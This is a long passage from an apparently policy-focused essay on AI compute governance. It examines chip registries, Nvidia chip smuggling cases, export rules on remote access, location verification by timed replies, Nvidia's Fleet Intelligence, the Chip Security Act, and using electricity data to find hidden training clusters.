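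Shavit applies similar reasoning to checking what the chips have been used for. In his scheme, each chip would save a fingerprint of the model in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days. Inspectors would look for a fingerprint from a forbidden training run. Suppose an owner with 100,000 H100s spends 30 days on a run of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about the size of Google's PaLM model. At full speed, the run would use about 1% of the chips, and each of those would have a 95% chance of saving at least one fingerprint. Inspectors would need to carry out about 244 inspections a month, or 3,000 a year, to have a 90% chance of catching the run. For a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which needs far more of the chips, 60 inspections a year would be enough.

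Shavit also estimated the staff needed for a worldwide system. To catch a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere, inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked a thousand chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Shavit assumed a world stock equal to 30 million H100s. The workload rises in proportion to the stock, so 50 million would require close to 390 inspectors, which is still a small agency. It would be harder to ensure that chips keep these fingerprints in a form their owners can't alter than to staff the inspections.

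These checks cover only declared chips. If a company never registers 50,000 chips, their serial numbers can't be selected for inspection, so no number of checks would reveal them. Warehouse auditors address this problem by also picking items off the shelf and looking for them in the books. Chip inspectors could likewise check whether the chips they find in data centres, repair shops and second-hand markets are registered, but they would still need access to the building. If nobody knows about a site, the only evidence in the accounts is the subtraction, which shows that chips are missing but not where they went.

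### Old chips, second-hand chips and Huawei

The subtraction works only if the authority knows how many chips exist and who first received them. It may not know this for chips sold before the registry began. Shavit warned in 2023 that governments might be unable to locate many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips already sold, and that stock has since grown to the equivalent of 20 million H100s. Makers and large buyers should still have the invoices, so the authority could register most owners retroactively. It would be harder to register the owners of chips that have already passed through several small companies, some of which may no longer exist.

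Unaccounted-for older chips become less of a problem for some purposes as the world total grows. If the total keeps growing by 2.5 times a year, the chips that existed at the end of 2025 will make up about 6% of it three years later, or less as some break down. That helps an authority that wants to watch whoever has the most computing power, but not one enforcing a fixed limit, because a million unaccounted-for H100-equivalents could still perform 10^26 FLOP in 28 hours. A registry is therefore more useful the earlier it starts, even before anyone has agreed what to use it for.

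Second-hand sales are an ongoing threat to a chip registry, because the maker isn't involved and both sides may prefer to keep the sale quiet. The best protection is to hold the last registered owner responsible for a chip until a buyer confirms the transfer, which gives honest sellers a reason to report sales. Random checks support this rule, because an owner who has secretly sold a chip can't produce it. But a seller could close down before the inspector comes, or sell to a buyer who registers the chip and then disappears with it. Car registries have the same problem, even though cars display their registration numbers in public.

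Chip makers outside the scheme, mainly Huawei, are a bigger problem. Townhall's column reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. An American registry would contain none of them. If each did only a third of an H100's work, these shipments would equal about 190,000 H100s, nearly as many as the 1% error. Epoch judged in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, at least by the chips' rated speed.

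An American registry can still help to keep Nvidia's chips out of China without counting Huawei's output. China's share of the world total is also small, at just over 5% by ownership at the end of 2025. But no one could verify a worldwide limit on training while one country's factories went uncounted. Shavit proposes placing inspectors at every advanced chip factory, including those in China, and watching sales of chip-printing machines for signs of new factories. That would require China's agreement, and China would presumably ask for inspectors at the factories that supply the United States.

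## What has chip smuggling shown about sales and shipment records?

No government has built a chip registry, but since October 2022 US export controls have tested the kind of records one would contain. The controls forbid companies to sell the most capable AI chips to Chinese buyers without a licence, and officials rely heavily on licence applications, invoices and shipping papers to enforce them. Smugglers have still diverted a great many chips, moving them to places or users that the sale or licence did not permit. This has been a hard test because some buyers will pay well to get round the ban. It has also tested only paperwork, since nobody kept a list of serial numbers or inspected randomly chosen chips.

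### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

Scher and colleagues put the number of smuggled chips at between 100,000 and 1 million H100s. That would be 0.5% to 5% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated existed worldwide at the end of 2025. Even 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in 12 days if they ran as a single cluster, though smuggled chips arrive in batches and probably end up with many owners. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, who studies compute governance at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes shipments ranging from a handful of chips to 10,000.

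Most other published figures come from particular investigations and are in dollars. According to Transformer, the Financial Times found in 2025 that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months after a brief stop in Southeast Asian ports. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS, a non-profit, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along regional trade routes and linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to a single Singapore company, Megaspeed. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* relays a Reuters allegation that a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, helped at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips reach Chinese companies.

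Dividing these sums by $31,000, the approximate price of an H100 in 2025, allows a rough comparison with the range from Scher and colleagues.

| Amount | What it covers | Status | Rough equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13.4 million | Chips that C4ADS traced along trade routes, 2022–2025 | Research finding | 430 |
| $1 billion | Chips reaching China in three months | Newspaper investigation | 32,000 |
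| $2.5 billion | Servers in the Super Micro case | Prosecutors' allegation | 80,000 |
| $4.6 billion | Megaspeed's purchases, wherever the chips went | Research finding | 150,000 |
| $7.5 billion | Shipments that Alice Huang allegedly helped arrange | News agency report | 240,000 |

The conversion probably overestimates the number of chips, because some of these prices include the rest of the server. The amounts also can't be added together, because the two Megaspeed figures may cover some of the same hardware and one of them measures purchases rather than diversion. If the quarter in the Financial Times figure was typical, that figure implies about 130,000 H100s a year, so the bottom of the range looks plausible. The top would require about $31 billion of smuggled chips, far more than any public case accounts for, but it could still be right because public cases include only the smuggling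 that somebody noticed.

The value of the chips that C4ADS traced along trade routes may be the most useful figure for judging shipment records. It was about half of one per cent of the value of the hardware in the Super Micro case alone. Customs codes that group AI chips with ordinary electronics probably explain part of the gap, and false paperwork explains more.

### The Super Micro servers

In March 2026, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds Nvidia's chips into servers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the co-founder is charged with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Prosecutors value the hardware at around $2.5 billion and allege that it went to China through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. According to Tom's Hardware, they describe falsified paperwork,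 dummy server shells, and real machines that were shipped onward after inspections. Prosecutors still have to prove these allegations in court.

If the allegations are true, neither paperwork nor inspections stopped this diversion. The papers gave a lawful destination, and people connected with the manufacturer helped deceive their readers. Comparing two documents is little help when the same people can falsify both. The dummy shells suggest that inspectors counted server cases without checking the chips inside. Switching on a few machines and reading the chips' serial numbers would have exposed the shells, but it would not have stopped anyone from shipping genuine servers the day after a visit. A criminal investigation exposed the alleged scheme, though Tom's Hardware doesn't report what prompted the investigation.

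Investigations can also come very late. In another case from March 2026, federal prosecutors in Georgia charged three people with allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China through Thailand in 2023. NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026) reports that one of them allegedly ordered 750 servers, worth about $170 million, from a California supplier on behalf of a Thai company. Six hundred of the servers contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. If these were ordinary eight-chip machines, they held 4,800 AI chips. The charges came more than two years after the alleged conspiracy, while a cluster of 4,800 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in two and a half days.

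### Megaspeed and the unopened boxes

The evidence about Megaspeed is more disputed. The company bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware for data centres in Southeast Asia, and American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating it for more than a year over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called his dealings with the company "completely normal" and said that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments of Nvidia chips and "counted every one".

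Huang gave senators a less reassuring account on 3 December 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he said computers often sat in boxes at data centres for weeks or months before anyone set them up. Nvidia had tried to inspect its shipments to Megaspeed, but Megaspeed blocked some of the attempts. Huang said Nvidia began to suspect that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating. The Justice Department was also investigating.

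Huang's two statements can both be true, because Nvidia could have counted every chip in use without knowing what was in the boxes. To detect diversion, it would have had to count both the installed and boxed chips and compare the total with everything Megaspeed had bought. A registry would make the same comparison worldwide, but the comparison fails for a single customer if that customer can keep some of the boxes closed.

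A buyer's data center capacity provides a rough check on its purchases. Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended its contract in April 2026 and gave its 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud provider. At 1 to 1.3 kilowatts per H100, that could power roughly 50,000 to 70,000 chips, less than half of what $4.6 billion would buy. Megaspeed may well have had other sites, so the difference isn't evidence of diversion. But a seller could make the same comparison before delivery and ask the buyer where the other chips will go.

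Nvidia's checks on Megaspeed were not independent either. The Korea Times reports that Jensen Huang had a personal relationship with Alice Huang and conceded that he had not reported it to Nvidia's board or the government. Lawmakers also said he had described Teter as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it. Nvidia has since created the post of chief compliance officer.

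Nvidia's public position on smuggling has also changed. In 2025, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 1 December 2026, he told House members in private that some American chips had been diverted, though one member said he did not specifically include Nvidia's (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026). Two days later, he told the Senate, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

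Huang blamed the length of the supply chain and said that the chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer". His explanation has some merit, given how many chips Nvidia sells through server makers, but it is also a convenient defence. *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes his prepared statement. In it, he denied only that Nvidia had supplied, or would supply, restricted chips to buyers it believed were sending them on to China. Many US export rules depend on what the seller knew, which gives a seller some reason not to find out. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that a Republican senator has demanded Commerce Department letters that would show what the government had told Nvidia.

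### Front companies, third countries and too few inspectors

A typical smuggling operation begins with a lawful sale. Grunewald told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China, after which the shell company disappears. C4ADS also found buyers using research projects as cover. The record of the first sale is accurate at the time of sale, and an official who reads it months later will find a real buyer and address. Only a check on that buyer, before or soon after delivery, would show that it has no data centre and no obvious use for 2,000 chips.

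Sending chips through a third country splits the record of their journey between two sets of documents. The exporter's documents cover the trip only as far as Kuala Lumpur or Singapore, and whoever ships the chips onward has no reason to tell the US government. Customs officers in other countries may hold some of the evidence and have no duty to look for breaches of US law. In October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español.

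The US government has responded by requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved buyers. In the first five countries, companies with American headquarters or an American parent need no licence, but their suppliers must send the Commerce Department monthly reports. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, the quantity and the date. That covers most of what a registry would need to record a first sale, but not the chips' serial numbers. Without those, an inspector who finds a chip in the wrong place can't easily tell which sale it came from.

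The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, is responsible for reading the reports and visiting the buyers. In 2025, Transformer described BIS's resources as so limited that cracking down on smuggling had proved "almost impossible". In Megaspeed's case, the seller was inspecting its own customer. BIS will also have to enforce a new licensing rule that it announced as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale interprets this wording as a sign of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule.

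Inspectors could use a registry to ask for chips by serial number, but an owner could still refuse to open the boxes. With its current number of inspectors, BIS would probably still discover many diversions only after the chips were gone.

### Paying whistleblowers

Large smuggling operations need people to order the servers, alter the labels, build the dummies and book the freight, and any of them could report it. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed without objection on 20 May 2026, would pay them to do so. NTD reports that BIS would have to set up a secure channel for reports and that credible ones would trigger a formal investigation within 60 days. A whistleblower whose original information led to a fine would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. The bill would also guarantee confidentiality and forbid employers to retaliate. Its sponsors modelled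 it on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's scheme for financial fraud whistleblowers.

A House committee had approved a matching bill in April, but after the Senate vote the proposal still needed to pass the full House and be signed by the president. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current term of Congress ends.

The bill would fund rewards from fines, so it would work better against established companies. An employee who exposed a large manufacturer might receive millions of dollars. But a front company that has already closed, or a buyer in China, probably won't pay a fine, so the people best placed to expose them could take the risk for no reward. The bill could still be more useful than additional paperwork requirements, because an insider can report that documents are false.

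### When the chip stays put and the user is elsewhere

Restricted users can also get access to chips without smuggling them. A company in Shanghai, for example, can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet and train a model on them while every chip stays at its registered address. Sales and shipment records would be complete and correct, and so would any report of the chips' locations.

Renting out computing power abroad to Chinese companies was apparently legal for several years. The US rules of October 2023 barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting out their computing power. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that such a service fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia,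 Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers. In the hearing transcribed in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chair, Tim Scott, referred to reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in the region.

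The new rule is meant to close this route. BIS filed it on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit had 90 days to get a licence.

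The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 15,832, so the limit is about 758 H100s. At 10^15 useful FLOP per second each, that many chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 15 days and 10^26 in a little over four years. The rule therefore allows medium-sized training but makes frontier training impractical at any one provider. For large sites, it is also much stricter than a limit reported by Tom's Hardware, under which Nvidia requires customers outside China to account for at least 51% of a cloud provider's computing services. That would still allow Chinese customers 4,900 chips in a data centre with 10,000.

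Enforcement depends on identity checks. A data centre has to find out who its customers are and who owns them, and a chip seller has to obtain evidence of those checks before shipping. The checks must cover indirect ownership, so that a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary. If the data centre won't provide the information, the law presumes that the seller knows of the forbidden use until the seller resolves the doubt. This improves on the system Huang described to senators, because a seller can no longer benefit when a customer withholds information.

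A front company can also rent chips. Renting may even be easier to hide than buying, because there is no cargo for customs officers to inspect and the customer can close its account when the work is done. A Chinese developer might also rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated providers. The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share work as a unified whole. That clearly covers one operator's connected sites, but it is less clear how unrelated providers would notice that they share a customer. For enforcers, the advantage of renting is that a provider can cut off a suspicious customer in minutes, which nobody can do with a chip already smuggled into Shenzhen.

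The rule also has a large geographical gap. It covers exports, and a chip in an American data centre has never been exported, so The National Law Review concludes that the rule does not reach computing power rented from inside the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is. There is some legal doubt too. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rules already prohibited this kind of rental, but Morrison Foerster calls that claim contestable. WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the bill.

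Supervised facilities would have the same problem if inspectors only counted the chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on remote use, but its training limits apply to everyone, so inspectors who can recognise a forbidden training run don't need to know who ordered it. If the rules barred particular users, as American export controls do, inspectors would need to know who the customers were. They would also need to know this to catch a customer who split one large run into pieces too small to require approval and used a different account for each, because only the customer's identity would link the pieces.

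## Can a chip report where it is?

Sales and shipment records show where a chip was meant to go, but smuggling has shown that they can be a poor guide to where it ends up. Location verification could check a chip's location remotely, long after the sale. Engineers have made it work on Nvidia's H100. However, it can identify only the country a chip is in, not the building, and it works only if the chip is switched on and able to respond.

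### Timing a reply

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate AI chips because its signals rarely get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, IAPS, 2024) instead recommends timing how long a chip takes to answer a message.

The method relies on a secret key, a long number that the maker builds into each chip. The chip can use this key to sign a message, which means doing a calculation that only the holder of the key can do but that others can check. A single check has four steps:

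1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which identifies the chip.
4. The server calculates how far away the chip could be, given the delay.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km:

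**greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

A cautious inspector could use the speed of light in a vacuum, which is about 50% faster than in optical fibre and gives a maximum distance to the chip of 1,500 km.

The chip is nearly always much closer than the limit, because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment delays traffic, and the chip needs time to sign. A quick reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow reply proves very little, since a nearby chip on a congested network could also reply slowly.

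For this reason the servers have to be close to the chips. In a worked example from *AI compute governance*, an online essay, a chip has 6 milliseconds to reply. A signal sent through a direct fibre could reach a chip 600 km away and return in that time. An honest chip would have to be within 100 km to meet the deadline at a more typical network delay of 0.03 milliseconds per kilometre.

### Why it finds the country and not the building

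Each server's measurement puts the chip inside a circle, and several servers can narrow the area to the overlap of their circles. Suppose an owner says a chip is in northern Malaysia. A server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 400 km, a range that includes Singapore. A second server, in Penang, gets a reply in 3 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 300 km and rules Singapore out. The Indonesian city of Medan is inside both circles, so the chip could be in Malaysia or Indonesia. But the whole overlap is more than 1,500 km from the Chinese mainland, which is enough for an official enforcing export controls on China.

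The check is harder near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server in Hanoi would need a reply from a chip within about 1.3 milliseconds to show that the chip was on the Vietnamese side.

| Round-trip time | Farthest the chip can be, through fibre | Comparable area |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | A large country, or several small ones |
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | A city and its surroundings |
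| 0.1 milliseconds | 10 km | Part of a city |
| 0.001 milliseconds | 100 m | A building |

The server would have to measure differences of about a millionth of a second to identify the right building. Variations in network traffic and in the time the chip takes to sign usually change the delay by more than that. IAPS puts the precision of delay-based methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the calculation and the network, compared with 3 to 100 metres for satellite navigation.

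That is precise enough for export controls, which mostly depend on which country a chip is in. Enforcing a limit on cluster size needs much finer measurements, because ten thousand chips in one warehouse could give much the same replies as ten thousand scattered across a city. IAPS suggests that regulators might one day use the method to spot large clusters in a region. But it treats locating a chip without any prior idea of where it is as an unsolved problem, and recommends starting with the easier task of showing that chips are outside restricted countries.

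### When a chip does not answer

A chip can't reply if it is broken, switched off, in transit or in a data centre without an internet connection. These cases all look the same from the server. The Nvidia computers that Megaspeed kept in boxes would not have replied for weeks or months, whether or not anyone intended to smuggle them.

Missing reports can still be useful leads. IAPS suggests investigating chips that have stopped reporting and chips whose usual delay suddenly changes, since either could mean that someone has moved them. There would be many false alarms. If 1% of 20 million chips were silent on a given day, an authority would have 200,000 to explain, so it would have to concentrate on owners with many silent chips or long gaps in reporting. It would also need a registry to know which chips should be reporting.

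Someone then has to visit the site. In a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen found that timed replies and physical inspections were the two best methods. They found timed replies more cost-effective and concluded that the best system would probably rely on them, with a small number of inspections added. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* likewise reserves site visits for high-risk exports because of the labour involved. It also considers video tours, which are cheaper but easier to stage.

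Timed replies should cost little, although the published estimates differ. In its report, IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 400 H100s. The H100 demonstration used servers rented from Google's cloud, so some of the new servers may be unnecessary.

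Older chips are another gap in coverage. Nvidia designed its location feature first for Blackwell, the generation after the H100, and was still exploring support for older models when TRT World reported on it in December 2025. The H100 demonstration suggests that location checks could work on at least one older generation, but each owner would have to install an update. Chips from makers outside the scheme, such as Huawei, wouldn't respond to the checks.

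Finally, a valid signature proves that whatever replied has the key, so the check is only as reliable as the key's protection. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), doubt that keys stored on chips are safe from an adversary who has the hardware. They propose recognising each chip by its physical quirks instead, and correctly re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests. These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether the method would tell millions of chips apart after years of wear.

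IAPS expects location checks to deter most smugglers but considers them vulnerable to technically advanced opponents. The checks are therefore better suited to catching front companies than to verifying a treaty between major powers.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced the main system now in use, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Data-centre operators install this free software on their servers to monitor the health of their chips. It also checks the chips' identity cryptographically and can estimate their location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. According to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, a Chinese-language news report, the software sends basic data about the chips and servers to an Nvidia cloud service. The software has no satellite positioning or remote off-switch.

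Fleet Intelligence was voluntary at first. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for all cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds". These companies can use it to show export-control officials at BIS what chips they have and where. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

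Starting with this group is sensible because smugglers often pose as small cloud companies, and Nvidia can refuse to supply a company that won't enrol. However, Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the rule or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The system also depends on customers' cooperation. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from everyone who uses the software. Unless the new rule changes this, a customer's chips could stop reporting without Nvidia knowing.

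Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a very small share of the total. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an interview from October 2026, Aqib Zakaria put American computing power at upwards of 30 million H100-equivalents and China's at about a million. Fleet Intelligence would cover about 0.3% of that combined stock if all its chips were H100s, and about 0.7% if they were all B300s, each worth 2.3 H100s. The stock includes other makers' chips, but even if Nvidia had made only half of it, Fleet Intelligence would cover at most 1.5% of Nvidia's part. The covered chips also have less computing power than the 290,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives as the low end of its estimate of what smugglers had taken to China by the end of 2025.

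Coverage should grow quickly if Nvidia enforces the requirement. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a reseller with customers in Malaysia, told Martin (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026) that his company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. He worries, though, that the new export rules will delay honest buyers.

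### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia could drop its requirement at any time, but the Chip Security Act would make some form of location checking a legal condition of exporting advanced AI chips from the United States. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group led by Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025).

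A later draft, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that permits location verification, using technology feasible on the day the law took effect. A timed reply to a landmark server would qualify, though exporters could rely on audits or company certification instead. The rule would apply only before an export or transfer, so it would not cover a chip already abroad until someone moved or sold it, and smugglers would not seek permission before moving chips.

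The draft also provides for stronger checks later. Commerce would have two years to study possible improvements, including how easily someone could tamper with each method and what that would cost. It would then have up to two more years to require any improvements it chose. Companies that adopted them early might get their export licences faster.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026. Its chairman, Brian Mast, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military. In July, senators added the bill to a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, according to a news report that Senator Jim Banks's office republished.

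On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval negotiators needed to include the Act in the final text of the defence bill. Eastland reported that Congress had passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act's chances were good. But it was not yet law, and the White House could still ask for changes. Because the latest version would also accept inventory checks, exporters might be able to comply without timing any replies.

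### Would it work, and would customers object?

The chip industry's first objection was technical. Townhall quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association as calling the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025, the association and other industry groups asked Congress to conduct a full feasibility review before legislating. Some critics argued that the original bill's 180-day deadline was too short because major changes to a chip's design take two to three years.

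James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, replied that Nvidia's own documents show the necessary key is already in its chips. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that a rollout could take as little as six months. Nvidia has since weakened the industry's case by requiring customers to use Fleet Intelligence. It is still fair to call the technology untested against determined smugglers, since 100,000 chips held by mostly willing customers don't test that.

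Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, and that a chip's location means little without knowing who is using it. The second point is correct, and the Commerce Department's new rule on remote access tries to address it separately. The first point seems weaker, because the Act doesn't require real-time tracking. Weekly location checks would reveal most diversions within days, provided somebody followed up when a chip stopped responding.

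The commercial objection is harder to assess. Opponents fear that foreign buyers will choose Huawei's chips to avoid American surveillance. Supporters expect American sales to grow, because officials may allow more exports if they can check where chips end up. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that without such checks BIS must choose between broad restrictions and large-scale smuggling. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* likewise presents the bill as a way to sell American chips more widely.

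Neither side has much evidence about how buyers would react. Nvidia's new requirement may provide some, though buyers may accept tracking only because the alternatives to its chips are worse. To allow for this uncertainty, Huizenga's draft would require a regular review of foreign competition and let Commerce, under certain conditions, waive the rules if foreign chips were undermining them.

### The dispute over hidden access

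In 2025, China's main cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as a backdoor, a hidden way for the US government to get into Chinese systems. Nvidia denied this and promised "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. Nvidia had commercial reasons to resist any suggestion of foreign control, since losing trust abroad could reduce its sales.

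A timed reply needs neither feature. It identifies the chip and shows roughly how far it is from the server, without revealing the data on the chip. IAPS describes the check as a way for owners to prove a claim about their chips, rather than a way for governments to watch owners against their will. The CAIS Action Fund points out that sites that stay offline for security could use audits instead.

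The bill would not ban hidden access, although supporters claim it would. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The clause it quotes says only that the Act may not be read as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. Huizenga's draft has the same limitation. It adds that the Act doesn't require anything that would undermine a chip's cybersecurity, but a company could still install such a feature voluntarily, and Congress could require one later.

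China's concern about later uses is reasonable, even though nobody has shown that Nvidia's chips contain a backdoor. IAPS itself discusses "region locking", in which a chip would slow down or stop working if nobody could verify its location. Fleet Intelligence also monitors the condition of the hardware, so it sends Nvidia more information than a timed reply would. Nvidia has published the software's code, so customers can check what it collects, but they still have to trust the chip and Nvidia's servers.

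An international agreement would make that trust harder to establish. China is unlikely to accept location checks that depend on keys and servers controlled by an American company, and the United States would have the same problem with Huawei. Both governments would need to be able to examine the software and how the chipmakers handle the keys, and to choose landmark servers that neither could secretly control.

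## What does electricity use reveal about hidden chips?

Someone can evade a location check by keeping a chip off the internet so that it can't reply, but they still need electricity to run it. Nearly all the power that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so a working cluster needs a large power supply and equipment to carry the heat away. An authority can look for both without a reply from the chip or help from its maker or owner.

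### What the load looks like

Most commercial buildings use much more power by day than at night. Owners of AI chips try to keep them busy around the clock because idle chips earn nothing, so the chips' power use is high and nearly constant. Koopmanschap and Barten describe power monitoring as a search through utility records for customers with this pattern.

The load is flat only when averaged over minutes or hours. During training, thousands of chips calculate in step, stop to exchange results and start again, so their power use rises and falls at the same time. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) includes recordings of brief dips while the chips wait for data and of bursts of work separated by short idle spells. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) compares a training cluster to a metal smelter that switches like a digital circuit. Real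 smelters draw as much power, but their load changes slowly.

These swings might help an investigator tell AI training from cryptocurrency mining or cold storage, whose electricity use has no obvious reason to swing in the same way. An ordinary meter can't show them, because it adds up the electricity used over fifteen minutes or an hour. The utility would need faster instruments where the site joins the grid. The operator could also smooth out the swings with energy storage at the data centre. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) proposes this because the fluctuations strain the grid, so honest operators have a good reason to install equipment that would also hide the pattern.

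### How much electricity a training run needs

A cluster's load depends on how many chips it has, but the energy needed for a whole training run depends on the size of the run. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 278,000 chip-hours. At 1.2 kilowatts per chip, including server and cooling, that comes to:

**278,000 chip-hours × 1.2 kW ≈ 330 megawatt-hours**

Scher and Thiergart equate a load of 6 megawatts with about 5,500 American homes, so one home uses about 9.6 megawatt-hours a year. The run needs as much electricity as 35 homes use in a year, or nearly 90 homes at the efficiency Meta achieved with Llama 3. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs a hundred times as much.

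Using more chips for the same work takes roughly the same total electricity but draws more power at any one time. A thousand chips would draw as much power as 900 to 1,200 homes for 12 days, while sixteen chips would draw as much as 15 to 19 homes for two years. Electricity records are therefore much better at exposing an evader who uses many chips to finish quickly than one who uses a few chips over a long period.

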